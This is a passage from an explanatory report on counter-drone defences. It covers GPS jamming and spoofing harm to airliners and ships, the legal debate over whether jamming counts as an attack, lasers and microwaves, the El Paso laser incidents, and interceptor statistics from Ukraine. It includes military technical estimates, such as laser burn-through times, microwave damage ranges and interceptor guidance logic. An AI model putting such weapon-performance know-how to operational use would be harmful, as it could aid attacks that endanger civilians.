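For the control link, the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are both fairly close to the drone, so the result depends on the drone's distance from each. If both transmit with equal power and the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone while the jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger. An attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer, so the jammer's signal keeps getting stronger relative to the pilot's as the drone approaches its target.

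### Airliners and ships

Aviation has the best records of harm to bystanders, because aircraft log lost signals automatically. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, reports 30.9 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2022, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. One flight can lose the signal several times, so these rates do not show the share of flights affected. The association names military forces as the largest source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation, but its figures do not separate jamming against drones from jamming for other purposes.

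IATA (2026) received 67 percent more reports of jamming and 193 percent more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, while the automatically recorded rate of GPS signal losses grew by 43 percent. Reports may have grown faster because crews now report a larger share of incidents. But the automatic records do not yet identify spoofing, so a real surge in it might not show up in them.

Spoofing is also more dangerous than jamming, because a crew notices a missing position sooner than a false one. False positions can set off a "pull up" warning when there is no mountain ahead, or prevent one when there is. Interference can also disable the equipment that prevents mid-air collisions. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Its director general, Willie Walsh, said that backup systems keep flights safe,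 and the 2025 accident figures list no loss of control in flight. President Aliyev said electronic warfare had affected Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which crashed, but fire from the ground did the physical damage.

The interference also affects countries that are not at war. In June, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace. On 9 November 2026, suspected GPS jamming over the Netherlands affected dozens of aircraft (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported more than 700 flights with suspected spoofing in Gulf air corridors by March 2026.

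Each large ship has a beacon, called AIS, that broadcasts the position given by its satellite receiver. Humphreys explains that an experienced crew soon recognises a false position and can navigate by radar and binoculars, but nearby ships still see the false position on their screens. On an average day, 130 to 150 vessels pass through the Strait of Hormuz, many of them very large.

*GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, by Windward, which sells ship tracking, counts about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. In the Gulf, Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours of the US attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, and more than 1,650 on 7 March. Some falsely appeared to be in Iranian ports, which can trigger sanctions alerts at banks and insurers. Qatar had already halted shipping for two days in October 2025 because of severe GPS disruption.

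The clearest link between jamming and counter-weapon use is in Russia. According to Windward, Russia jams satellite navigation at all its oil export ports to deter drone attacks. The company counted about 750 affected vessels around Nakhodka, on the Pacific coast, in the last quarter of 2025. Windward profits from concern about jamming, and its count has not been independently checked, but the pattern is physically plausible because a jammer strong enough to protect an oil terminal also covers the ships that load there.

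### Emergency services and permission to transmit

Harm to ambulances and hospitals is much harder to count than harm to aircraft, because an airliner records a lost signal while a dispatcher's failure to reach an ambulance leaves no comparable record. Jamming can drown out emergency services' radios, disable satellite navigation in their vehicles, and disturb communications networks that take their timing from satellites. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that Federico Mantellassi, a researcher at UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, has said that humanitarian services are seeing knock-on effects. This is one expert's observation and does not show how many patients were affected.

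International radio regulations require states to prevent harmful interference, which governments do domestically by deciding who may transmit. In the United States, military units must seek approval to use the radio spectrum against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks and ordered a review of how to speed up spectrum approvals. His concern about delays is reasonable, since a drone can arrive while an application is pending. But the approval process also protects airports and ambulance radios from interference, and officials held responsible only for delays have a reason to check requests less carefully.

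### When the drone carries explosives

A jammed receiver recovers some time after the transmitter stops, but jamming can cause permanent harm if a drone's warhead falls and kills people. If the American test of relatively reversible effects applied to jamming, a jammer would pass it over a test range but fail it if it brought an armed drone down in a town.

Whether jamming saves lives depends on the drone's target. Suppose that occupied homes cover a fifth of the ground where jammed drones may fall, and that every drone explodes on landing. Jamming ten drones aimed at apartment blocks reduces the number that hit homes from ten to about two, but jamming ten aimed at an air base outside the town raises it from none to about two. The defender often does not know the target, so deciding whether to jam a drone or let it fly on is harder than deciding whether to jam it or shoot it down over empty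 fields.

Jamming a drone far from people, such as over farmland, puts fewer of them at risk. But a jammed drone may fly on, as the one that strayed into Estonia reportedly did.

### Drones with no link to cut

One way attackers avoid jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot through an optical fibre that unwinds as it flies. The fibre carries commands and video as light, so radio jammers cannot disrupt them. Such drones now make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. Fibre adds weight and can snag on trees, and pilots would probably not accept these drawbacks if radio worked well. The shift therefore suggests that Russian jamming is effective against radio-controlled drones.

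*Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese firm is selling 100 km reels in Russia. This shows that suppliers expect demand for longer range, but it does not prove that a drone can usefully fly that far carrying both the reel and a warhead.

A control cable cannot stretch the hundreds of kilometres that a Shahed flies, so long-range drones need other ways to resist jamming. Russia has equipped some Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, to compare the ground below with stored map images, according to the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Satellite jamming affects these drones much less, because they use the images to correct the drift of their inertial sensors.

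*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that other Russian long-range drones carry cameras and join a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others. Defenders can still jam these drones because they use radio, but blocking one signal path leaves others open.

UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026) reports that electronic warfare both disrupts drones and drives innovation in them. For short-range drones, that innovation has so far often kept a person in control. A fibre-optic link lets the pilot watch the target until impact and turn away from a civilian at the last moment. When onboard AI recognises and follows a target after the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If jamming makes such software worthwhile, then a defence that does not itself kill anyone encourages weapons that steer themselves to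 the target without supervision.

Electronic warfare probably speeds up automation, but it is not the only cause. Ukraine's interceptor makers are automating partly because skilled pilots are scarce, and armies facing no jamming would still want one person to manage several drones. Public evidence on how often self-guided drones hit the right target would show how much this shift matters, but neither army has an interest in publishing it.

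### Does jamming count as an attack?

Whether jamming or sending false signals counts as an "attack" determines which rules of IHL a defender must follow. The rules on proportionality and most of the rules on precautions apply only to attacks, meaning acts of violence. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, explains that some IHL rules limit every military operation, but that the rules on attacks give civilians significant additional protection.

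Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, describe the traditional view that jamming is generally not an attack because its effects are temporary and destroy nothing (*Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Articles of War, 2024). On this view, jamming becomes an attack if the side using it intends to kill, injure or destroy, for instance by making aircraft collide. They consider it debatable whether jamming is an attack when such harm is foreseeable but not intended.

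Whether jamming an explosive drone counts as an attack is debatable. In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs, a legal researcher at Ghent University, considers a hypothetical case in which one state fires GPS-guided drones at its enemy's headquarters. The enemy jams GPS over a wide area, and one drone hits an apartment block and kills civilians. Nijs concludes that the jamming is an attack, because the defender could reasonably foresee that drones would crash and cause physical damage.

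The legal scholar William Boothby, writing about similar interference by cyber means, takes the opposing view. He argues that a defender who deflects a weapon without choosing where it lands only diverts violence that the other side began. Nijs replies that the test requires only foreseeable harm, not control over the point of impact. Interceptor missiles support his reply, since a defender who fires one at a drone does not choose where the debris falls either, and lawyers readily call that an attack. Boothby's supporters can answer that a missile is itself violent, while a jammer adds no explosive of its own.

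Nijs takes the test of foreseeable harm largely from writing on cyber operations, and states disagree about it even in that field. The title of Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, refers to divergent national interpretations. Foreseeability still seems the better test for armed drones, because it focuses the defender on the people under the flight path, who face the same danger from the warhead whether or not anyone classifies the jamming as violence.

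If jamming counts as an attack, civilian deaths do not automatically make it unlawful. The jammer's target is the drone, which is a military objective by nature, so the deaths in the apartment block count as incidental harm. The rules on proportionality and precautions then apply, and they may require using a missile, a gun or a laser instead. If the drones may carry a second navigation system, jamming might not work. Nijs argues that this makes the military advantage less concrete, so the law allows less civilian harm. As more drones navigate by stored images, jamming over a crowded town becomes less useful and harder to justify legally.

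If jamming is not an attack, the defender must still take constant care to spare civilians and protect people under its control from the effects of military operations, but it would not have to carry out a formal proportionality assessment or choose the least harmful means. On Nijs's account, the side that launched the drones need not count deaths that the jamming causes, because the jammer's own assessment covers them. If lawyers kept that conclusion but did not classify jamming as an attack, neither side would have to count the people in the apartment block.

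The launching side also has duties in either case. Nijs argues that it may have to make its drones robust against known interference, for example by combining GPS with another form of guidance. This makes the drones more precise but also harder to stop, so the law may encourage the use of drones that jammers cannot defeat.

The defender's responsibility is clearer when they use spoofing or takeover to choose where a drone goes. A defender who steers an enemy drone into civilian homes has directed an attack at civilians. Landing it in an empty field is the safest result that any electronic method offers, but this works only if the defender can control the drone.

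Hospitals have legal protection whether or not jamming counts as an "attack". The First Geneva Convention requires armies to respect medical units at all times, and the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as forbidding intentional disruption of a hospital's medical communications. Lawless and Nasu object that a hospital's radio traffic usually looks like everyone else's, so a jamming crew may be unable to tell which signals to spare. Crews therefore have reason to locate hospitals on a map before switching on a wide-area jammer.

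## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Jamming has little effect on a drone that is controlled through a fibre-optic cable or steers by stored images, but directed-energy weapons can still burn its skin or disrupt its circuits. A laser heats a small patch of one drone until something breaks. A high-power microwave weapon emits a wide beam of strong radio energy that disrupts the electronics of every drone within it. Neither weapon fires a projectile, which makes both attractive for use over inhabited land, but a beam that misses its target keeps travelling and a disabled drone still falls to the ground.

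### How a laser brings down a drone

A laser must stay on the same few centimetres of a moving drone until the skin burns through, a wing weakens, the battery catches fire or the camera stops working. Engineers call this time the dwell time. Tracking software keeps the beam on the spot, because no operator could do so by hand at a range of a kilometre. *Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks* (2021), which models lasers that protect armoured vehicles, measures the effect by the power that reaches each square metre of the target. That power depends on the laser's output and wavelength, the range, the width and quality of the beam, the turbulence of the air and the shaking of the mount.

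Even a perfect beam widens with distance. *Pulsed Laser Interactions with Space Debris* (2013) gives a formula for the spot it makes:

spot radius = 2 × wavelength × beam quality × distance ÷ (π × mirror diameter)

Beam quality equals 1 for a perfect beam and is larger for a real one. An infrared laser with a perfect beam, a wavelength of 1.07 micrometres and a 20-centimetre mirror makes a spot about 3 millimetres in radius at 1 kilometre. Turbulence and shaking widen the spot, and if its radius grows to 2 centimetres, a 20-kilowatt laser delivers about 1.6 kilowatts per square centimetre. If the drone's skin fails after receiving 3 kilojoules per square centimetre, burning through it takes about two seconds. At 2 kilometres the spot covers four times the area, so burning through takes about 7.5 seconds, during which a Shahed flies almost 400 metres.

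A laser also engages only one drone at a time. Under the same assumptions, it could burn through about five Shaheds while a group of them closed from 2 kilometres to 1, if it lost no time switching between them. With the same spot size, a 150-kilowatt beam would burn through a Shahed at 2 kilometres in one second. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, about 150 kilowatts was feasible in 2024, and the Pentagon planned to reach 500 kilowatts between 2025 and 2030.

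Weather is harder to overcome. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, lists fog and storms among the conditions that weaken some directed-energy weapons (GAO, 2023). *Powering the Space Elevator* (2026) explains that even in clear air, small turbulent eddies broaden a laser beam and make its brightness fluctuate. The developers of Israel's Iron Beam laser said it would be usable about 90 percent of the time, according to Israel Hayom's *Meet Israel's new Iron Beam laser defense system* (2025). Attackers can use weather forecasts to send drones during the other 10 percent, so Israel needs to keep Iron Dome's missiles alongside the laser.

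### Lasers in combat and in trials

The United States put its first operational directed-energy weapon aboard the USS Ponce in 2014, according to DiMascio and Feickert's *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons*, but Israel has reported the most combat use. In *Scores of Enemy Threats Intercepted by High Power Lasers* (2025), Israel's Ministry of Defense announced that prototypes less powerful than the Iron Beam laser had stopped "scores" of threats. The Jerusalem Post (2026) puts the number at around 40 drones, which the Lebanese group Hezbollah launched in autumn 2024. The ministry called the interception rates outstanding but did not publish them, so the number of failed attempts is unknown.

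Rafael, which leads the Iron Beam project, describes it as a 100-kilowatt-class laser with a range of up to 10 kilometres. The ministry announced in December 2025 that Iron Beam was in the field, but on 12 March 2026 the Israeli military acknowledged that it was not using the laser regularly in the war with Iran. The air force later explained that it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference. Military officials told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that too few batteries existed, and the newspaper noted that the main threat came from ballistic missiles, which Iron Beam cannot yet stop. A shortage of batteries is a plausible reason, since each short-range laser protects only a small area and a few operational batteries may not be enough to defend a country.

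Britain has tested its DragonFire laser but has not used it in combat. In tests off Scotland, the laser shot down drones that "can fly up to 650km/h", according to the UK government's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*. The announcement does not give the drones' speed when hit or the number of failed attempts. Britain keeps DragonFire's range secret and plans to fit the laser to a destroyer by 2027. France set up two 2-kilowatt lasers to protect the Paris region during the 2024 Olympics, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026).

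### How microwaves disrupt electronics

Microwave energy enters a drone through its antennas, its wiring and gaps in its casing, and creates unwanted voltages in circuits built for a few volts. A weaker dose may restart the flight computer, and a stronger one can destroy components. The weapon does not depend on the drone's radio link, so it can in principle stop drones that jammers cannot. It also needs less precise aim than a laser. Fog and rain disturb microwaves less than they disturb light, though heavy rain may still weaken them.

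The range of a microwave weapon depends on how it delivers its energy. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026) compares a continuous beam with short pulses. The continuous beam damages electronics by heating them, which takes about 1.5 seconds at 20 metres and 6 seconds at 40 metres. The time grows with the square of the distance, so 200 metres would take two and a half minutes. Pulses concentrate the same average power into brief peaks, whose voltage can break down components without heating them first. In the simulation, a weapon that transmitted 1 percent of the time achieved a 90 percent chance of stopping a drone at 4.7 times the range of the continuous beam.

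The drone's construction matters as much as the weapon. In another model, *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025), vulnerable drones were almost certain to fail within milliseconds, but the chance of stopping hardened or shielded ones could stay below 50 percent even after long exposure. Makers can add metal shielding, which adds some weight, so a weapon that works on today's cheap drones may work less well on later ones.

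There is little public evidence from real weapons. Epirus, an American company, reported that its Leonidas microwave weapon stopped all the drones in a swarm of 49 at a demonstration in 2025. This supports the idea that one weapon can stop many drones at once, but the company staged the event. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said in August 2026 that the military had shown it could defeat a drone with a laser and with microwaves. He added that it still had to learn to use them in operations, according to DefenseScoop's *border task force shoots down ‘cartel-linked’ drones with AV laser* (2026). The task force is now trying both weapons on several military bases.

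### What a stray beam can harm

The lasers in these weapons usually emit infrared light, which people cannot see, so they don't blink or look away. The eye's lens focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes the eye far more vulnerable than a drone's skin. The beam can injure eyes far beyond the range at which it can burn anything else.

Published exposure limits give an idea of the distance. In 2013 the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, whose guidelines many countries follow, set a limit of 50 watts per square metre for a ten-second exposure to a 1.07-micrometre beam. A 20-kilowatt beam falls to that level when it covers 400 square metres, a circle about 22.6 metres across. The laser in the earlier example focuses its beam from a 20-centimetre mirror onto a drone 1 kilometre away. If the beam misses, it widens by about 20 centimetres per kilometre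 beyond the drone and reaches the limit after roughly 110 kilometres.

This calculation ignores the air, which would greatly shorten the distance for a beam running along the ground. A beam pointing upwards leaves most of the haze behind within a few kilometres. Twenty kilometres away, the beam is about 4 metres wide, and an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would cross it in about a sixtieth of a second. The guidelines allow a stronger beam for such a short exposure, but this one would still be about six times the limit. The limits include a safety margin, so exceeding them would not necessarily cause injury.

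Reflections are less predictable. A flat, shiny panel can send much of the beam in a new direction, while a curved surface spreads the light so widely that it soon weakens. Crews can reduce both dangers by firing only when the sky behind the drone is empty. To do this, they need good information about other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position.

Microwaves are more likely to harm equipment. In the simulated continuous beam, the electric field is about 250 volts per metre at 40 metres, where damaging a drone takes six seconds. The field falls in inverse proportion to distance, reaching about 10 volts per metre at 1 kilometre, the level at which manufacturers test medical equipment for home use under the international standard. Devices closer to the weapon, such as an insulin pump in a house behind the drone, could face stronger fields than they were tested for, and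 pulsed weapons produce much higher peaks. Airliners are better protected because regulators require them to withstand strong radio fields. GAO notes that the long-term health effects of directed-energy weapons are unclear.

As with jamming, the drone still comes down with its battery and any warhead, so the choice of where to fire matters to people on the ground.

### The ban on blinding lasers

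Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1995 and in force since 1998, bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. The Protocol defines serious disability as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. At 20/200, a person must be 20 feet away to make out what most people can see at 200 feet.

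An anti-drone laser can blind someone just as a banned weapon can, but the ban does not cover it because it is designed to burn airframes. The Protocol also expressly excludes blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment such as a drone's camera. The ban covers only unenhanced vision, so it does not protect soldiers looking through binoculars, even though the lenses concentrate more of the beam into their eyes.

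The drafters based the ban on design because armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Many of those lasers could damage eyes, so few governments would have accepted a ban on every laser capable of blinding. But a rule about design does little to stop a crew from turning a lawful anti-drone laser on people. Two other rules fill much of this gap. The Protocol requires armies to take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding anyone, including by training their troops, and IHL forbids weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering. For air defence, feasible precautions would surely include checking for aircraft behind the target.

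The CCW applies to armed conflicts. Several states have declared that they will also observe Protocol IV in peacetime, but the protocol does not cover a laser fired at a suspected smuggler's drone, because that laser is not designed to blind. Airline pilots near the Mexican border therefore depend on aviation law and on coordination between US agencies, which was poor in February 2026.

### The shots near El Paso

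The laser in Texas was the US Army's 20-kilowatt AMP-HEL, a vehicle-mounted version of a weapon made by AeroVironment. Border officers, not soldiers, fired it first, according to DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026), which cited unnamed sources. A military task force had trained the officers, but its troops had no authority to shoot down drones in that area. One source said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved the loan.

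The FAA and the Pentagon had arranged to discuss the laser's safety on 20 February, but the officers fired it near Fort Bliss before then, according to The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff*. The FAA was concerned that lasers can blind or distract pilots, the article reports. An official told ABC News (2026) that the officers had not informed the FAA.

Late on 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace within 10 miles of El Paso closed for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". It lifted the order after about eight hours, following White House intervention (Shepardson, 2026, *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*). Shepardson dates the closure to 18 February, but the other accounts place it on the night of 10 to 11 February. Airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon let CBP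 use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*).

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said publicly that the government had stopped an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, replied that members of Congress had heard a different account, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Duffy later denied that poor communication had caused the problems, as Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) recounts. The press accounts of the shot itself differ:

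| Outlet | What happened to the object | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DefenseScoop | Officers shot it down | Several unnamed sources |
| ABC News | Officers shot it down; one source called it a balloon | Two unnamed sources with direct knowledge |
| Michigan Public | Officers shot it down; it now appears to have been a party balloon | One unnamed official |
| The Week, citing CBS News | Officers shot down one balloon | Several unnamed sources |
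| Associated Press | The laser did not hit a target | No source given |

DroneXL gives another version, with four balloons. Most of the evidence suggests that the laser hit at least one balloon, but all of it comes from unnamed sources. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said on the record that the incident was a "joint agency" mission and that the government was still working on communication, according to Associated Press' *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026).

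The Pentagon's own news service later described three shots in August as the laser's first use to defeat cartel-linked drones on the southern border (Lopez, 2026, *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*). If that is correct, the laser did not bring down a cartel drone in February, although some other system might have.

The second mistake came about two weeks later, when soldiers destroyed the border agency's drone near Fort Hancock. Shepardson dates it to 25 February, while Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, gives 26 February. In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time commercial flights continued.

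The agencies also disagreed about the law. Senator Tammy Duckworth described the dispute in a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate (Duckworth 2026). The FAA said that the Pentagon had not supplied the data the FAA needed to assess the risk before the El Paso shot. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded the shot and that the law did not require FAA approval. Duckworth answered that the same law requires the two agencies to jointly assess the risk to the airspace before anyone fires. Both legal points can be true, because a duty to assess risk jointly does not give the FAA a veto.

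### From the test range to the November agreement

The military and the FAA tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March, firing it at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 from several distances. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that up to eight seconds of fire at the weapon's maximum effective range caused no structural damage, according to a DefenseScoop account that C4ISRNET quoted. The result is reassuring about distant airliners, but less so about a helicopter at half that range, where the beam would be about four times as intense. It also does not show whether the laser could injure pilots' eyes.

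Pilots' safety therefore depends mainly on the automatic shut-off. In tests, the laser did not fire when it detected signals from aircraft flying behind simulated targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). It also shut down once because of an unrelated aircraft approaching an airport in Albuquerque, many miles away. That error did not endanger anyone, but it suggests that the laser might often shut off near a busy airport, where drones are especially dangerous.

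Aaron Westman, an executive at AeroVironment, gave examples of the checks the laser runs each time an operator presses the trigger. They cover whether the beam points away from protected zones, whether the laser has locked onto a target and whether the hardware and software are working. None of his examples concerns whether the target is hostile. These checks protect passing aircraft, but they would not stop an operator from firing at a party balloon or a border agency's drone once the laser had locked onto it.

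On 10 April the two agencies announced that they had completed the safety assessment. They concluded that proper controls were in place and that such systems "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" (FAA (2026)). The announcement does not mention eye exposure, and a task force spokesperson declined to give DefenseScoop the text of the accompanying agreement. C4ISRNET noted that it did not seem to settle who has the final say when the military, the border agency and the FAA all have jurisdiction.

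The military resumed firing in August. Its officials said the laser brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity at the border fell by three quarters (CBS News, 2026). The laser may have deterred smugglers, but two weeks is too short to rule out that they paused or moved to other routes. In October the government restricted drone flights below 400 feet in a strip reaching 1.15 miles north of the border (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*). This leaves fewer harmless drones for a crew to mistake for hostile ones, but crews could still mistake balloons for drones.

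On 9 November 2026 the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Transportation, Energy and Justice announced a wider agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems. According to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026), it commits them to work with the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian radio use, on technical requirements, field tests and data sharing. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems "quickly", in line with the Pentagon's push for faster approvals. If the FAA wants more protection, it can add its own measures, including closing airspace.

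The FAA already closed airspace on its own authority in February, which cancelled flights and diverted medical evacuations. Assessing a system before anyone uses it should make such closures rarer. The agencies have not published the agreement, though, and *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson had nothing to add when asked for it. So the public cannot check whether the FAA may forbid a shot, or whether the border agency must now tell the army before launching a drone.

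## Interceptors and falling debris

Some drones now fly without a radio link to jam, and working laser batteries are still scarce, so defenders rely heavily on kinetic interception, which means hitting incoming weapons with something solid. The debris lands on whatever is below, and sometimes the interceptor comes down on a house.

### Guns, missiles, nets and interceptor drones

Guns are the cheapest method per shot. Ukraine's mobile fire groups drive trucks carrying machine guns or light cannon to a drone's expected route and shoot at it as it passes. Some modern cannon set a timer in each shell as it leaves the barrel, so the shell bursts just ahead of the drone and releases a cloud of metal pellets. The cloud makes up for small aiming errors, but the pellets and any bullets that miss still fall to the ground.

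Most anti-aircraft missiles carry a warhead and a proximity fuse, a sensor that sets off the warhead near the target so that its fragments do the damage. The fragments may cut a ballistic missile apart without destroying its explosive, which then detonates on the ground. The PAC-3, a newer missile of the American Patriot system, reduces this danger by colliding with its target. According to *Iskander*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, such missiles have particular difficulty with a target that swerves, because they must hit it directly.

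Net-carrying drones catch small quadcopters, and some can tow them away or lower them by parachute. This is the safest kinetic method to use over a crowd because the defender has some control over where the target lands. Nets that a small drone can carry do not work against a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms and flies too fast for them.

Interceptor drones ram the target or explode beside it. Ukrainian models reach roughly 300 kilometres an hour and carry a small charge. According to *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026), these interceptors and mobile fire groups together catch most slow drones. Crews can also use some interceptors against ground targets, but in defence they have one clear safety advantage over missiles, because a pilot who finds no target can often fly the interceptor back or land it in a field.

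### The last seconds

Software turns radar data into a track of the target, can propose which crew should respond, and can fly the interceptor drone towards the point where it should meet the target. In Ukraine's trial of the 95-percent-automated interceptor, onboard software took over the steering once the operator had approved the strike.

In that software, an image detector draws a box around the target in the camera picture, and a tracker keeps the box on it from frame to frame. The steering follows a rule that sailors use to avoid collisions: if another ship gets closer while staying on the same bearing, the two ships will collide. An interceptor needs to collide with its target, so whenever the target drifts across the picture, the software turns the interceptor until the drift stops. It does this many times a second, while a pilot on the ground reacts more slowly and sees the video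 late.

Missiles have steered themselves in a similar way since the 1950s, using heat or radar reflections. An interceptor can now use a cheap camera and a small processor to identify a drone by its shape. This lets it finish the engagement even if hills or jamming cut its radio link, though nobody can call it off once the link is lost.

The time an interceptor has to close on a drone depends on the speed of both. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour gains on an ordinary Shahed at about 115 kilometres an hour. If its camera first picks out the Shahed at 400 metres, the chase lasts another 12 seconds. Russia increasingly launches jet-powered versions that fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). The interceptor cannot catch one of these from behind.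 If it meets one head-on, the two close the same 400 metres at 700 kilometres an hour, which takes two seconds.

In two seconds the software can correct the interceptor's course, but a person hardly has time to notice that the object in the picture is a light aircraft and break off the attack. Whoever approves a head-on interception therefore relies on the radar track, because no one has seen the target yet.

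### Interception rates and who counts them

An interception rate is the number of weapons stopped divided by the number launched, and both numbers usually come from the defender. Ukraine publishes the most data. Its air force releases totals that others add up, but these compilers do not all count the same things. Espreso's *Ukraine's air defense rates hit new low as Russian strikes intensify* (2025) reports an ABC News count for October 2025 that covers drones of every type and includes those that defenders "suppressed", mostly by electronic means. For October 2026, the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) covers only Shaheds. A private analyst, Owl Insight, compiled the drone figures for November in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

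Counting is harder for ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound. The air force has not disclosed how many Russia launched this autumn. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) therefore compares the official number of interceptions with a launch estimate from a group of open-source researchers. RUSI used a dataset compiled by Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk for two types, the ground-launched Iskander and the air-launched Kinzhal.

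| Period | Weapons | Launched | Stopped | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Drones of all types | 5,312 | 4,242 | 80% | Espreso |
| October 2026 | Shaheds, propeller and jet | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| November 2026 | Long-range drones | 6,421 | 5,284 | 82% | Owl Insight |
| September 2022 to October 2025 | Iskander and Kinzhal missiles | 939 | 227 | 24% | RUSI |
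| September to November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | about 331 | 26 | 8% | NV |

The drone rows are not strictly comparable, because only some counts include decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shaheds, Gerberas (a lighter type) and decoys destroyed in October 2026. The armed forces' count, which covers only Shaheds, is 4,859. If both counts are right, about 2,300 of the drones destroyed that month were Gerberas or decoys, which are far less dangerous than Shaheds.

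Russia's switch to jet-powered Shaheds has probably lowered Ukraine's interception rate more than anything else this year. The rate had climbed from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March, which Ukraine's Defence Ministry credited to new air-defence systems (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). In October, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of propeller Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jets, so a jet was three times as likely to get through. In one week of late November, it shot down 77 percent of the jets and neutralised 91 percent of other drones, but 255 jets still got through (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

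All these drone totals combine the work of fighter aircraft, missile units, gun crews, interceptor pilots and jammers, so they measure the performance of the whole defence, not how often an interceptor drone hits its target.

The average interception rate of 24 percent for ballistic missiles is also misleading, because results varied widely between attacks. RUSI found that Ukraine stopped no Iskanders or Kinzhals in 273 of the 345 attacks, and all or most of them in 18. A missile's chance of being shot down depended largely on whether one of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries was in range. The fall to 8 percent this autumn may reflect a shortage of ammunition, since NV cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon was holding back about 60 Patriot interceptors. RUSI had already suggested in 2025 that steeper trajectories or better decoys were making the Iskander harder to hit, and both explanations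 may be true.

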